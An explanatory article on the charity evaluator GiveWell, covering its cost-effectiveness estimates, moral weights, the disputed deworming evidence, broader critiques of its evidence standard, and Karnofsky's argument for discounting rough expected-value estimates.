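# Criticisms of GiveWell's approach and their bearing on effective altruism's turn to AI

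## What GiveWell does and how it judges charities

GiveWell is an American charity evaluator. Its researchers estimate how much good a donation to a programme does, publish the calculation, and direct donors' money to the programmes with the highest estimates, most of them in global health in poor countries. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started it in 2007 after leaving their jobs, with $300,000 that GiveWell says they raised from former coworkers. Hassenfeld still runs it. *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* (Green, 2022) describes it as an early leader of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and time. They give to causes including malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and the dangers of advanced technology.

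Karnofsky and Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007. On 8 September 2011, *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) introduced a GiveWell project that would consider giving opportunities of any kind. By 27 August 2014, GiveWell had renamed that project the Open Philanthropy Project. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy became separate organisations on 1 June 2017. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

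In the accounting year from February 2025 to January 2026, GiveWell (2026) raised $616 million, 49% more than the year before, and directed $427 million to programmes in 32 countries. Using the method described below, it estimates that this money will save about 86,000 lives, counting only the grants whose main purpose includes preventing deaths. GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026. Much of the growth comes from Coefficient Giving and its main partner Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put their promised support at $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have separate staff and finances, but Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld sits on Coefficient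 Giving's (GiveWell, 2017).

### One estimate, step by step

GiveWell compares programmes by their cost-effectiveness, or how much good a dollar does. It expresses this as a multiple of the good the dollar would do if given as cash to very poor people.

This example uses invented round numbers. A charity spends $1 million delivering a medicine to 50,000 children at $20 each. Without the medicine, 1% of them, or 500, would die of a particular disease within the year. In a randomised trial, researchers let chance decide which children received the medicine, so that they could attribute a difference in deaths between the two groups to it. They found that it cut deaths by half. The evaluator suspects that the medicine will do less well outside the trial and counts only four-fifths of the effect, which is a 40% cut in deaths. The charity therefore prevents 200 deaths at $5,000 each. If each death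 prevented is worth 120 units of good, the $1 million buys 24,000 units, or 0.024 per dollar. A dollar of cash buys about 0.003 units, so the programme scores 8 times the cash benchmark.

Suppose a more sceptical evaluator counts only two-fifths of the trial's effect. The cost and the disease are the same, but the charity now prevents 100 deaths and scores 4 times the benchmark. GiveWell says its funding threshold is 6 times the benchmark as of May 2026. The first evaluator would fund the programme and the second would not, only because they trust one study to different degrees.

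Real estimates have more parts, as in the worked example for Uganda in GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023). The Against Malaria Foundation buys bed nets treated with insecticide there, and each net costs $4.25 to deliver. GiveWell assumes that households use 63% of the nets, that 1.8 people sleep under each, and that 17% of those people are under five, which brings the cost to $22.15 per young child. The right-hand column below shows the calculation.

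| Step | Figure for Uganda | Result for a $1 million grant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per additional child under five sleeping under a net | $22.15 | About 45,000 children |
| Years of protection from each net | 2 | About 89,000 child-years |
| Yearly death rate from malaria and associated causes without nets | 0.64% | About 570 deaths expected |
| Reduction in those deaths | 51% | About 290 deaths averted, at $3,400 each |
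| Value of averting one such death | 116 units | 10 times cash |
| Older people's deaths averted and later income gains | 41% of all modelled benefits | About 17 times cash |
| Other benefits and drawbacks | +38% | About 24 times cash |
| Adjustments specific to the charity | −4% | About 23 times cash |
| Other funders moving their money away from nets | −32% | 15.5 times cash |

The adjustment in the last row lowers the programme's score by about a third. If a large body such as the Global Fund would have paid for some of the nets anyway, a donor's gift partly frees that body's money for other uses. GiveWell therefore tries to count only what would not have happened without the donation.

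### Discounts and judgement calls

GiveWell starts its estimate of the reduction in deaths from pooled randomised trials, in which distributing nets cut malaria cases by 45%, then adjusts it for factors including mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide. The evidence for income gains is much weaker. Two studies of historical campaigns to eradicate malaria found that people earned more as adults where the campaigns had succeeded in their childhood. GiveWell cuts that effect by 70% because it doubts the quality of the evidence. Income still makes up 32% of the modelled benefit in Uganda, and GiveWell says it is nervous about basing so large a share on evidence it calls "speculative and uncertain".

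Discounts of this kind can be larger. According to the Happier Lives Institute's critical review, *A dozen doubts about GiveWell’s numbers*, GiveWell cuts the measured effect of deworming by 87% as a "replicability" adjustment.

GiveWell sets discounts such as 70% or 87% by judgement, not by formula. *How we work, #3* states that the organisation takes no study's results at face value and that its answers necessarily involve judgement. To keep one person's opinion from being decisive, GiveWell typically has two or three researchers who did not investigate a grant review the case for it, and it sometimes hires outside experts to examine particular studies (GiveWell, 2023). These reviews are a better check on carelessness than on assumptions that everyone at GiveWell shares.

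GiveWell also publishes ranges for its main inputs, based on how unsure its staff are about them. In the Uganda estimate, varying only child deaths from malaria within the plausible range moves the result between 8 and 21 times cash, and varying only other funders' behaviour moves it between 10 and 20. GiveWell calls its estimates "extremely rough" and advises against taking them literally, but also describes them as the most important single input into its grant decisions. These positions are compatible if GiveWell uses the estimates to separate very good programmes from ordinary ones. They would be harder to reconcile if it used them to rank a programme at 15 times cash above one at 13, but it says it relies on other factors, such as a charity's record, when scores are close.

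Another weakness is that the estimates are predictions. In its 2023 analysis of nets, GiveWell conceded that it had paid less attention to whether its earlier predictions had come true. It has since done more to check. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes a study made before the largest grant in its history, for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Net campaigns there reach different provinces at different times, so GiveWell's researchers compared nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. They found fewer malaria infections and fewer child deaths on that side. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give, since neighbouring provinces may differ in other ways, but it tests the nets where GiveWell meant to spend the money. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher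 to repeat the analysis.

### Putting deaths and income on one scale

To compare a bed net with a cash grant, GiveWell needs an exchange rate between lives and money. It calls its exchange rates moral weights. The unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for one year. On that scale GiveWell (2025) counts averting the death of a five-year-old as 134, of a newborn as 84 and of a forty-year-old as 86. Averting a lifetime of disability from clubfoot counts as 30. (The Uganda estimate used 116 for a child under five.)

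Early in 2019 GiveWell derived its moral weights mainly from its own staff's values, counting a child's death averted as 48 and an adult's as 85. It then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya. They valued averting deaths more highly relative to income than GiveWell's staff did, and valued young children's lives well above adults'. GiveWell raised both figures to 100. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors how they valued deaths at different ages and used their answers to shape the present curve.

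So the value of saving a child roughly doubled relative to the value of income, without any new finding about nets or vaccines. GiveWell says it remains unsatisfied with the weights, which it says lack a clear rationale. It also says that if it doubled the value it places on consumption, some programmes that raise incomes would cross its threshold, and it would expect to fund more of those and fewer that save lives.

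The cash benchmark uses the same unit. GiveWell estimates what it costs to double consumption for someone living on $2.15 a day, in dollars adjusted for local prices, and gets about 0.003 units of value per dollar. Until November 2025 it based the benchmark on the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor households with no conditions. GiveWell then concluded from new research that this programme does three to four times as much good as it had thought. It kept the old value as the benchmark, so that past and present scores stay comparable, but no longer tied it to GiveDirectly. The word "cash" can therefore mislead, because a programme that just meets the threshold of 6 is, on GiveWell's current figures, only one and a half to two times as good as GiveDirectly's actual transfers.

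GiveWell sets the threshold according to how much money it expects to have. It aims for a level at which it can fully fund everything it finds above the threshold, so the threshold falls as donations grow. In 2022 a top charity had to reach 10 times cash. In 2025 GiveWell generally required 8 times, although it puts the average across that year's grants at about 16. In 2026 it lowered the threshold from 8 to 6, which it estimates may allow around $90 million of grants that it would not otherwise have made that year.

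### The two funds

GiveWell's top charities must be cost-effective and, since 2022, must also have a high likelihood of substantial impact. GiveWell removed its deworming programmes from the list under this rule. Four top charities remain: the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies mosquito nets; Malaria Consortium, which gives children preventive malaria medicine in the rainy season; Helen Keller Intl, which distributes vitamin A; and New Incentives, which pays Nigerian caregivers small sums to have their infants vaccinated. The Top Charities Fund pays only for these programmes.

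The All Grants Fund is open to anything that clears the threshold, including work with a much less certain outcome. Its reasoning is based on expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A grant with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives and no effect otherwise has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as a grant certain to save 100. Only the certain one would suit the Top Charities Fund. Hassenfeld wrote in *The Maximum Impact Fund is now the Top Charities Fund* that the All Grants Fund could support "riskier grants with high expected value".

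Examples on GiveWell's *All Grants Fund* page include $1.3 million for a randomised trial of whether planting trees raises Rwandan farmers' incomes, $18.2 million to help five African governments introduce malaria vaccines, and $5.2 million for another year of deworming. GiveWell believes that these grants, taken together, do more good per extra dollar than the top charities, though it is less sure of each one.

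Donors who choose between the funds have less control over where money goes than the names imply. GiveWell says that if more people give to the Top Charities Fund, it may spend less of its flexible money on top charities and more elsewhere. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, programmes outside the top charities received 71% of the money it directed in the 2025 accounting year, the first time these programmes had received a majority. GiveWell attributes the shift to the top charities' particular funding needs that year and says its opinion of them has not changed.

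### Two opposite complaints

Critics have attacked this system from both sides, mostly over the evidence GiveWell asks for and less over whether the multiple should be 6 or 10. Some say GiveWell asks for too little, accepting weak evidence when a program is cheap and might do a lot of good. Their main example is mass deworming, which means giving cheap anti-parasite pills to all the children in an area without testing each child. Dan Stein, the chief economist at IDinsight, told Green that the problem with the main deworming evidence is that it comes from "one study in one region", though he still thought deworming was a good investment.

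Others say the bar is too high. GiveWell looks for effects that researchers can measure and price, and these critics argue that it therefore passes over efforts to improve institutions, speed up economic growth and reduce existential risks (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential). Some of them count advanced AI among those risks. Stein also touched on this side of the argument, telling Green that GiveWell had presented its charities as the highest-impact in the world, but that "highest impact is contingent on having a certain type of data".

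## The dispute over the deworming evidence

Some donors made deworming a priority before GiveWell did, partly because of a cost estimate that was wrong by a factor of about 100. The estimate appeared in *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a large reference work that the Gates Foundation funded. DCP2 compared treatments by the cost of preventing one disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. It gave a figure of $3.41 for soil-transmitted worms, which made deworming the second-cheapest way to improve health in the book.

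Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give more and to choose charities by their results, relied on DCP2 when it launched in 2009. In *Neglected Tropical Diseases* (2012), the group wrote that its own estimate of about $5 per DALY made deworming the best charitable option it could find. Karnofsky had pointed out in GiveWell's March 2010 blog post *Cost-effectiveness estimates* that another published estimate for the same kind of treatment was $280. He thought it fair to call deworming a "best buy" but wrong to rate it several times better than vaccines.

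Will Crouch (now William MacAskill), a co-founder of Giving What We Can, defended the figure in a comment under the post. He argued that donors mostly need to know which charities are better than others, so a bias that inflated every estimate equally would do little harm. He also thought the uncertainty favoured deworming. He wrote that if there were a 10% chance that it was a twentieth as good as the estimate, and a 1% chance that it was twenty times as good, its expected value would be twice the estimate. The expected value is only about 1.1 times the estimate if the estimate is right in the remaining cases. But GiveWell later used an argument of the same form, in which a small chance of a very large benefit makes up for a bigger chance of almost none.

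GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*, from 2011, describes what its staff found after months of correspondence with six scholars. Nearly all the benefit in the DCP2 spreadsheet came from preventing one symptom, mental impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet's creator had entered the number of children at risk as the number affected, which inflated the total by a factor of about 20, and had misread the size of the population, which inflated it by a further factor of five. Someone had also swapped two entries in a source table, which gave a mild impairment a severity score nearly as high as that of blindness. Correcting five errors raised the cost estimate from $3.41 to $326.43. The figure for schistosomiasis, a worm infection that people catch from fresh water, had a misplaced decimal point and should have been $336 instead of $3.36.

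GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too harsh because it left out long-term effects, and put its best estimate at $30 to $80. It still called deworming highly promising. Giving What We Can kept recommending two deworming charities, but with much less confidence. It argued that the charities hand programmes over to governments, so a few years of their work might lead to many years of treatment, but it had no measurement of how many.

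### The Kenyan school trial

The evidence for long-term effects comes mainly from one trial. *Worms* (Miguel and Kremer, 2004) studied a programme in Busia, a poor farming district in western Kenya, where a Dutch charity brought deworming pills and lessons on avoiding worms to 75 primary schools with more than 30,000 pupils. Because the charity could not reach every school at once, the schools were divided into three groups of 25 by assigning every third school on an alphabetical list to the same group. The first group started treatment in 1998, the second in 1999 and the third in 2001, and schools not yet treated served as the comparison.

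Miguel and Kremer compared schools instead of individual pupils because treating some pupils also protects their classmates from worms, which pass between children through soil and water. A trial that compares treated with untreated pupils in one school, as earlier trials did, will miss part of the benefit because both groups gain.

To measure attendance, field workers visited each school unannounced about four times a year and noted who was there. Miguel and Kremer estimated that, allowing for spillovers, deworming raised attendance in treated schools by at least seven percentage points, reducing absence by a quarter. They also found fewer infections among children in untreated schools up to six kilometres from treated ones. They put the cost of an extra year of schooling through deworming at $3.50, but found no improvement in exam results.

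### The "worm wars" of 2015

Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine published two reanalyses of the trial in 2015, and the public dispute that followed became known as the "worm wars". *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme* (Aiken, Davey and colleagues, 2015) repeated the original calculations with the original methods and corrected the mistakes. The table shows the main changes, as reported in *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* (Hicks, Kremer and Miguel, 2015).

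| Effect of deworming, in percentage points | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or heavy infections in treated schools | −25 | −31 |
| Attendance in treated schools | +5.5 | +5.5 |
| Attendance of untreated pupils in treated schools | +5.6 | +5.6 |
| Infections in schools within 3 km | −11 | −9 |
| Infections in schools 3–6 km away | −10 | −5 |
| Attendance in schools within 3 km | +2.9 | +2.3 |
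| Attendance in schools 3–6 km away | −1 | −4 |

The corrections barely changed the effect in treated schools, but the two sides disagreed about the neighbouring schools. Aiken and colleagues found little evidence that attendance rose there, or that deworming reduced anaemia. Hicks and colleagues said the spillovers were real but reached three kilometres instead of six. Both descriptions fit the corrected numbers, which show a small gain in the nearer schools and a larger but very uncertain loss in the farther ones. The corrections weakened any case for deworming that relied on its effect on attendance across a whole district.

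The second reanalysis was more damaging. Davey, Aiken and colleagues (2015) used different statistical methods and analysed each year separately before combining the years. They worried that the number of attendance checks was related both to attendance and to whether a school was receiving treatment. They found some evidence, with a high risk of bias, that deworming improved attendance, and no evidence that it improved exam results.

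Hicks, Kremer and Miguel replied that splitting the data by year left too little statistical power to detect an effect. They also objected that Davey's team had given small schools as much weight as large ones, had counted some months before treatment began as treated, and had ignored spillovers. They said the attendance effect lost statistical significance only when several of these choices were combined. As a further check, they dropped the schools that switched from comparison to treatment during the study. Attendance was still 5.9 percentage points higher in treated schools. If deworming had no effect, a gap at least that large would be expected less than 4% of the time.

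Hicks and her colleagues were defending work that two of them had written, but this check is persuasive because it avoids the switching that had worried the critics. It cannot rule out every bias, however. For instance, the treated schools also had health lessons, so the pills may not account for the whole effect.

### Small effects on weight, large effects on income

Other researchers pooled the results of many deworming trials. Reviewers for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, found no average effect of mass deworming on nutrition or schooling, and reviewers for the Campbell Collaboration reached the same conclusion. Kevin Croke and colleagues, including Hicks, Kremer and Miguel, used more data from the same pool of trials and found that treated children gained weight.

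The two sides' estimates later converged. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, an overview of school health programmes, puts the average weight gain at 0.11 kg in Cochrane's 2019 review (plausible range −0.01 to 0.24 kg) and 0.13 kg in the rival review (0.03 to 0.24 kg). Only Cochrane's range includes zero, and only just, which is why its team reported no clear effect and the other team reported a significant one.

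An average this small can hide a larger benefit to the children who have worms. If, hypothetically, a quarter of the children in an area were infected and each of them gained half a kilogram, the average gain across all the children would be 0.125 kg. Researchers on both sides accept that treatment greatly helps children with confirmed infections. They disagree about treating everyone, including the many children with few worms or none.

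Hicks and colleagues also complained that Cochrane's reviewers had left out the studies of long-term effects. In one, children who had been infants near the treated Kenyan schools did better on cognitive tests ten years later. In another, Ugandan children with more years of deworming had higher literacy and numeracy scores. A third found higher adult incomes after an early twentieth-century campaign against hookworm in the American South. Cochrane's rules gave it reasons to leave them out, since the American study was not a randomised trial and the others were still unpublished. But its reviews offered little evidence on adult income, the benefit GiveWell cared about most.

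GiveWell estimated the long-term economic benefit of deworming from surveys of the Kenyan pupils about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. Researchers compared pupils whose schools had started deworming early with those whose schools had started later. The early group had received two to three more years of deworming. Joan Hamory and colleagues published the 20-year results in 2021. GiveWell pooled the earnings and consumption data from all three surveys and calculated that the early group was about 11.5% better off.

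This is a very large return on a few cheap pills, and the statistics behind it are weak. In a review for the charity-research group SoGive, Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues gave the p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme if deworming had no effect. The p-value was 0.297 (about 30% of the time) for earnings and 0.058 for consumption, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

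Nobody has shown how deworming would raise incomes so much. Lewit-Mendes and colleagues calculated that the average weight gain is too small to explain the increase, and they found it odd that the short-term effects were small and the long-term ones large. They still thought the income effect in Busia was more likely than not to be real, because the study of neighbouring infants and a second, smaller experiment there also supported it.

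### How GiveWell could doubt the evidence and still pay

GiveWell (2016) told donors that most of its staff thought deworming would more likely than not have little or no impact. It still recommended deworming, which it estimated to be roughly 5 to 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, because the pills cost so little and the possible gain was so large.

GiveWell's later calculation shows how the sum works. The pooled effect from the three surveys is 0.109 on the natural logarithm of income, which corresponds to the 11.5% gain. Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, explains that its staff count only 13% of this, the replicability adjustment:

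0.109 × 0.13 ≈ 0.014

That leaves an income gain of about 1.4%, which GiveWell assumed would begin eight years after treatment and last 40 years. Before considering the trial's income results, GiveWell's researchers thought a gain of about 1% plausible, and they raised this to 1.4% after taking the results into account. Most of the estimated benefit therefore came from their starting assumption. A 13% chance that the full effect is real, with no effect otherwise, would give the same average, but GiveWell did not derive its figure that way.

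GiveWell then reduces the effect again because the Kenyan children had unusually many worms, partly as a result of flooding during the trial. GiveWell's *Summary of 2020 Worm Burden Model* compares the infections in each programme's area with those in Busia. The model counts a heavy infection as four moderate ones and ignores light infections, for lack of evidence that they do much harm. Every programme GiveWell supported at the time scored below Busia.

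Deworming costs so little that even a tiny gain in income can justify it. Suppose a hypothetical adult earns $1,000 a year and grew up in a hypothetical area with a tenth of Busia's worm burden. The 1.4% gain shrinks to 0.14%, or $1.40 a year. Over 40 years, discounted at 4% a year back to the time of treatment, that is worth about $20. Two to three years of pills at about $1 a year cost less than $3.

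Deworming was thus already a bet on a small chance of a large gain, which complicates the complaint that GiveWell funds only what researchers have proved. But the bet was based on a trial, and GiveWell could learn more by having researchers interview the same people again, as it did when it helped pay for the 20-year survey. Before the results arrived, its staff estimated about a 25% chance that the survey would find another consumption gain as large as the one in the previous survey. The gain turned out to be much smaller.

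### Do the benefits fade?

In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on happiness, noticed that the measured benefits of deworming shrank from one survey to the next, while GiveWell assumed that they stayed constant for 40 years. The institute calculated that they faded by 12% a year. It said this would cut the total benefit by 60% and push nearly all of GiveWell's deworming charities below GiveWell's threshold, which was then 10 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers.

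Cohen replied under the post by the institute's researchers, McGuire, Dupret and Plant. He agreed that GiveWell had given the decline too little weight, but he also found a mistake in the researchers' model. They had started from the average effect over all three surveys and reduced it over time. If the benefits really fade, the early ones must be larger than average. In February 2023 McGuire added a note to the post accepting that a higher starting point was reasonable, which implied a cut of 10–30% instead of 60–70%.

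GiveWell settled on 10%. It gave half its weight to the view that the benefit is constant and half to the view that it fades. For the second it discounted each survey separately, as Cohen describes:

| Years after treatment | Effect on log earnings | Effect on log consumption | Combined effect | Share GiveWell counts | Income gain it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | 0.234 | Not measured | 0.234 | 7% | 1.6% |
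| About 15 | 0.069 | 0.30 | 0.185 | 8% | 1.5% |
| About 20 | 0.039 | 0.09 | 0.066 | 19% | 1.3% |

The lifetime benefit totaled 0.115 in log units if it stayed constant and 0.093 if it faded. The average, 0.104, is about 10% below the old figure.

The decline received only half weight, partly because a quarter of the participants were still in school at the first survey and researchers did not measure farm profits until the second. Of ten other studies that followed children's incomes into adulthood, three suggested shrinking effects, two suggested growing effects and five suggested a mixture. Cohen called this review of other studies shallow and the half weighting highly subjective.

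The measured effect fell by more than two-thirds between the first survey and the last, yet the gain GiveWell assumes fell only from 1.6% to 1.3%. GiveWell discounts more surprising results more heavily, so its estimate stays close to the 1% it started from. McGuire and colleagues had also objected to this, writing that if prior beliefs almost entirely determine the estimate, GiveWell should say so and defend those beliefs in public. Cohen conceded that GiveWell's reasoning about the decline was not on its website. This criticism has held up better than the 60% figure.

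Lewit-Mendes and colleagues raised a different objection, that a dewormed child who grows up to get a better job may have taken it from someone else. The trial would record a gain for the treated group even if the district as a whole was no richer, and if the loser came from the comparison group, the gap between the groups would widen. GiveWell had deducted 3% for this. SoGive's larger deduction, together with smaller changes, lowered the estimate from 12–19 times cash to 6–10 times. Its researchers admitted basing the size of the deduction partly on intuition.

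### From top charity to planned exit

GiveWell took its four deworming programmes off its top-charity list in August 2022, after it changed what it promised donors about the charities on that list. The programmes did not meet the new promise, but Green reports that GiveWell still estimated them to be highly cost-effective, with "a small chance they may lead to large income gains". The old dispute over the Kenyan data does not appear to have prompted the decision.

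GiveWell has since been withdrawing from deworming for more practical reasons. In May 2025 it recommended $1.4 million for Deworm the World, a programme of the charity Evidence Action that helps governments run deworming (GiveWell, 2025). The grant continues support in four Nigerian states, where GiveWell thinks children still face a moderate risk of infection. It also pays for a final year, 2027, in Kenya and the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa.

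In Kenya, the share of children with soil-transmitted worms fell from about 32% in 2012 to 6% in the 2021–22 survey, so further treatment would do less good. The programme in Pakistan was barely 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers and took up a lot of staff time. GiveWell no longer considers deworming a high priority, though it worries that infections in Kenya could return if treatment stops altogether.

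GiveWell has also reviewed about $10 million of grants it had made since 2013 to help Indian states run their deworming days. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), published in January 2026, gives a best guess that the grants were 8 times as cost-effective as giving cash, with a middle range of 2 to 16 times. Government records from five states show that the share of children treated rose from about 55% to 80% within three years of Evidence Action's arrival. GiveWell could not tell how much of this rise would have happened anyway, and it had not paid for surveys before the work began. Two sets of surveys also gave different estimates of how far worm infections had fallen. GiveWell concluded that it would make the grants again, but it did not re-examine its assumption about how much deworming raises lifetime income.

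## Objections that GiveWell's standard leaves out too much

The dispute over deworming was about how much to trust one trial. Other critics think GiveWell relies too much on trials in general, and so neglects political institutions, economic growth and people's own reports of how well their lives are going.

### Institutions, growth and wellbeing

Randomised trials often miss a charity's effects on the institutions around it, as Clough argued in *Effective altruism's political blind spot* (2015). Suppose a charity opens good clinics in a district where the public ones are poor. The families who switch may be the ones who used to complain to officials, and once they leave, the government can let the public clinics decline. The poorest families, who still use those clinics, would then be worse off. If the trial uses them as its comparison group, their loss makes the charity's effect look larger.

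The economist Daron Acemoglu made a wider argument the same year, in a *Boston Review* forum on effective altruism. He wrote that when outsiders provide services people expect from the state, it may become harder to build trust in the state and to develop its abilities in other areas. He also thought watchdogs such as Amnesty International might be essential to changing bad regimes, even if nobody could precisely measure the effect of a dollar given to them.

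Other objections concern fairness. Gabriel's *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* discusses the complaint that the movement overlooks equality, urgency and rights. In the *Boston Review* forum, he argued that donors who seek the largest total benefit will neglect people who are expensive to help, such as those in remote places or with disabilities. Alice Crary, in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, raises an objection that GiveWell could not answer by improving its calculations. She attacks the more basic premise that our ability to relieve suffering places the same demands on us whether the suffering is in front of us or anywhere else on earth.

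The philosopher Peter Singer replied to the forum's critics that effective altruists would work for large-scale reform if its expected value were higher. Kuhn called this a rhetorical move in *The Slippery Utilitarian*, and Singer's reply leaves open whether anyone has seriously looked for such reforms. In *Effective altruism*, Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017) replied to Gabriel that the movement is much broader than health programmes backed by trials. This is a fair defence of the movement but a weaker defence of GiveWell, which mostly funds health programmes.

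GiveWell accounts for some side effects, such as other funders moving their money away from nets, but that adjustment does not cover the political pressure that worried Clough. In *Effective Altruism's Blind Spot*, Koch and Klop argue that effective altruists systematically underestimate the unintended harms of both nets and cash transfers.

Supporters of economic growth make the simpler argument that growth has lifted far more people out of poverty than charity has. In 2020 Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead, who had defended the movement against Gabriel three years earlier, argued that donors should pay for research and advocacy on growth in poor countries. The development economist Lant Pritchett described the goal to the political writer Yascha Mounk as "getting to Denmark". Countries that got there became highly productive, built capable states and made their governments answer to citizens.

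A hypothetical case shows the appeal and the difficulty of funding advice on economic reform. Economists spend $10 million advising a country of 100 million people who earn $1,000 a year each. If the advice led to a reform that raised incomes by 5% for ten years, it would be worth $50 billion. With a 1% chance of success, the expected gain is $500 million, or 50 times the cost. With a 0.01% chance, the expected gain is $5 million, or half the cost. Nobody knows how to tell these cases apart in advance. Economists disagree about which reforms cause growth, and advisers can rarely show that a government would not have acted without them.

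The Happier Lives Institute agrees with GiveWell that programmes' effects should be measured, but it would measure how much they raise people's own rating of their lives, usually from 0 to 10, and for how long. Treating depression may barely change incomes or deaths, so it scores poorly in GiveWell's units even if patients feel much better. The institute also doubted the income gains that GiveWell expects from bed nets. There is good reason for doubt, since the evidence comes from campaigns that aimed to eradicate malaria, whereas nets only reduce it.

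Self-reports still require value judgements, such as which score marks a life that is neither good nor bad. Suppose a child whose life is saved will rate it 4 out of 10. Each year is worth 4 points if the neutral score is 0, 2 points if it is 2, and minus 1 point if it is 5. Using self-reports also does not always change how charities rank. In 2023 Cohen reviewed the institute's case for StrongMinds, a charity that treats depressed women in Africa with group therapy, and estimated that the charity was about a quarter as cost-effective as the programmes GiveWell was funding at the margin.

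GiveWell has partly addressed these objections with grants outside its top charities. For example, it has funded a group that helps governments ban the pesticides most often used in suicides. But these grants mostly go to health programmes whose effects its staff can estimate in deaths averted. Growth policy and democratic accountability have not become main areas of its grantmaking.

In *Effective altruism, global poverty, and systemic change*, Gabriel and McElwee (2019) noted that members of the wider movement neglect political work on poverty that offers medium value with medium confidence, yet accept work on human extinction, where the possible value is enormous and confidence is low. Gabriel and McElwee suspected that this was due to a preference for political neutrality. GiveWell at first avoided both kinds of work, and in 2011 Karnofsky explained why he was not swayed by enormous possible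 value.

### Ranking causes by rough expected value

Karnofsky set out his reasons in GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, in August 2011. He was answering people who wanted GiveWell to calculate more. Their method, which he called "explicit expected value", was to make a very rough estimate of the good a dollar does, judge that the estimate was as likely to be too low as too high, and rank charities by it.

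Karnofsky's examples included MacAskill's argument that, on the DCP2 figure, a deworming charity would be excellent even if it wasted a quarter of its money. They also included some people's view that charities working against human extinction must be the best, because saving humanity is so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

He compared this to choosing a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. By that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

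Karnofsky wanted donors to treat charities the same way. They should start with a prior, which is what they believe about the value of donations before they see the estimate, and pull the estimate towards it. This is a Bayesian adjustment. In his example the prior follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 (an average donation) and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is X, and its error has a standard deviation of s. Each counts in proportion to 1 divided by its variance, the square of its standard deviation, so the prior has a weight of 1 and the estimate has a weight of 1/s²:

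(0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) ÷ (1 + 1/s²) = X/(1 + s²)

Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. An estimate of 10 becomes 5 if s is 1 and about 0.1 if s is 10.

Karnofsky then assumed that the error grows with the size of the estimate. Someone who guesses that a donation does 1,000 units of good could easily be wrong by 1,000. Setting s equal to X gives X/(X² + 1), which approaches zero as X becomes large.

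| Estimate | Adjusted value if the error stays at 1 | Adjusted value if the error equals the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 |

In the last column, bigger claims count for less. Karnofsky used this to answer a puzzle that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had named Pascal's Mugging. In the puzzle, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm a vast number of people by magic if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a number large enough that paying has a higher expected value than refusing.

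People often try to be cautious about such a claim by assuming a 99.99% chance that it is completely wrong. If the claim promises a million units of value, its expected value is still 100 units. Karnofsky's formula reduces that to about a millionth of a unit. He thought this matched common sense, because a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm an astronomical number.

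### What GiveWell took from the formula

Karnofsky extended the argument in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (November 2011). With one very rough estimate, the adjusted value can never exceed 0.5. With K independent estimates that agree, the maximum is half the square root of K, which is 1 for four estimates and 5 for a hundred. He concluded that when information is poor, a donor should examine a charity from as many angles as possible instead of refining one calculation. He doubted that several cost-effectiveness estimates would count as independent, since they tend to share data and assumptions.

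He did not want donors to use the formula in practice. Nobody knows the right prior for a charity, and he preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it. Amodei agreed in the comments on GiveWell's blog, comparing explicit expected value calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on earth, which is valid in principle but unworkable. Another commenter, Jonah S., objected that charities may differ in value by factors of thousands, and that intuition is often insensitive to differences of that size.

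GiveWell later quantified some of these adjustments, as in its replicability adjustment for deworming. Its staff also face the optimizer's curse, which means that the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) treats Karnofsky's post as a proposed solution, although he did not mention the curse directly. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell's staff admit that they do not know whether their own solution is correct. Checking it would require comparing their guesses with true values that they typically never observe.

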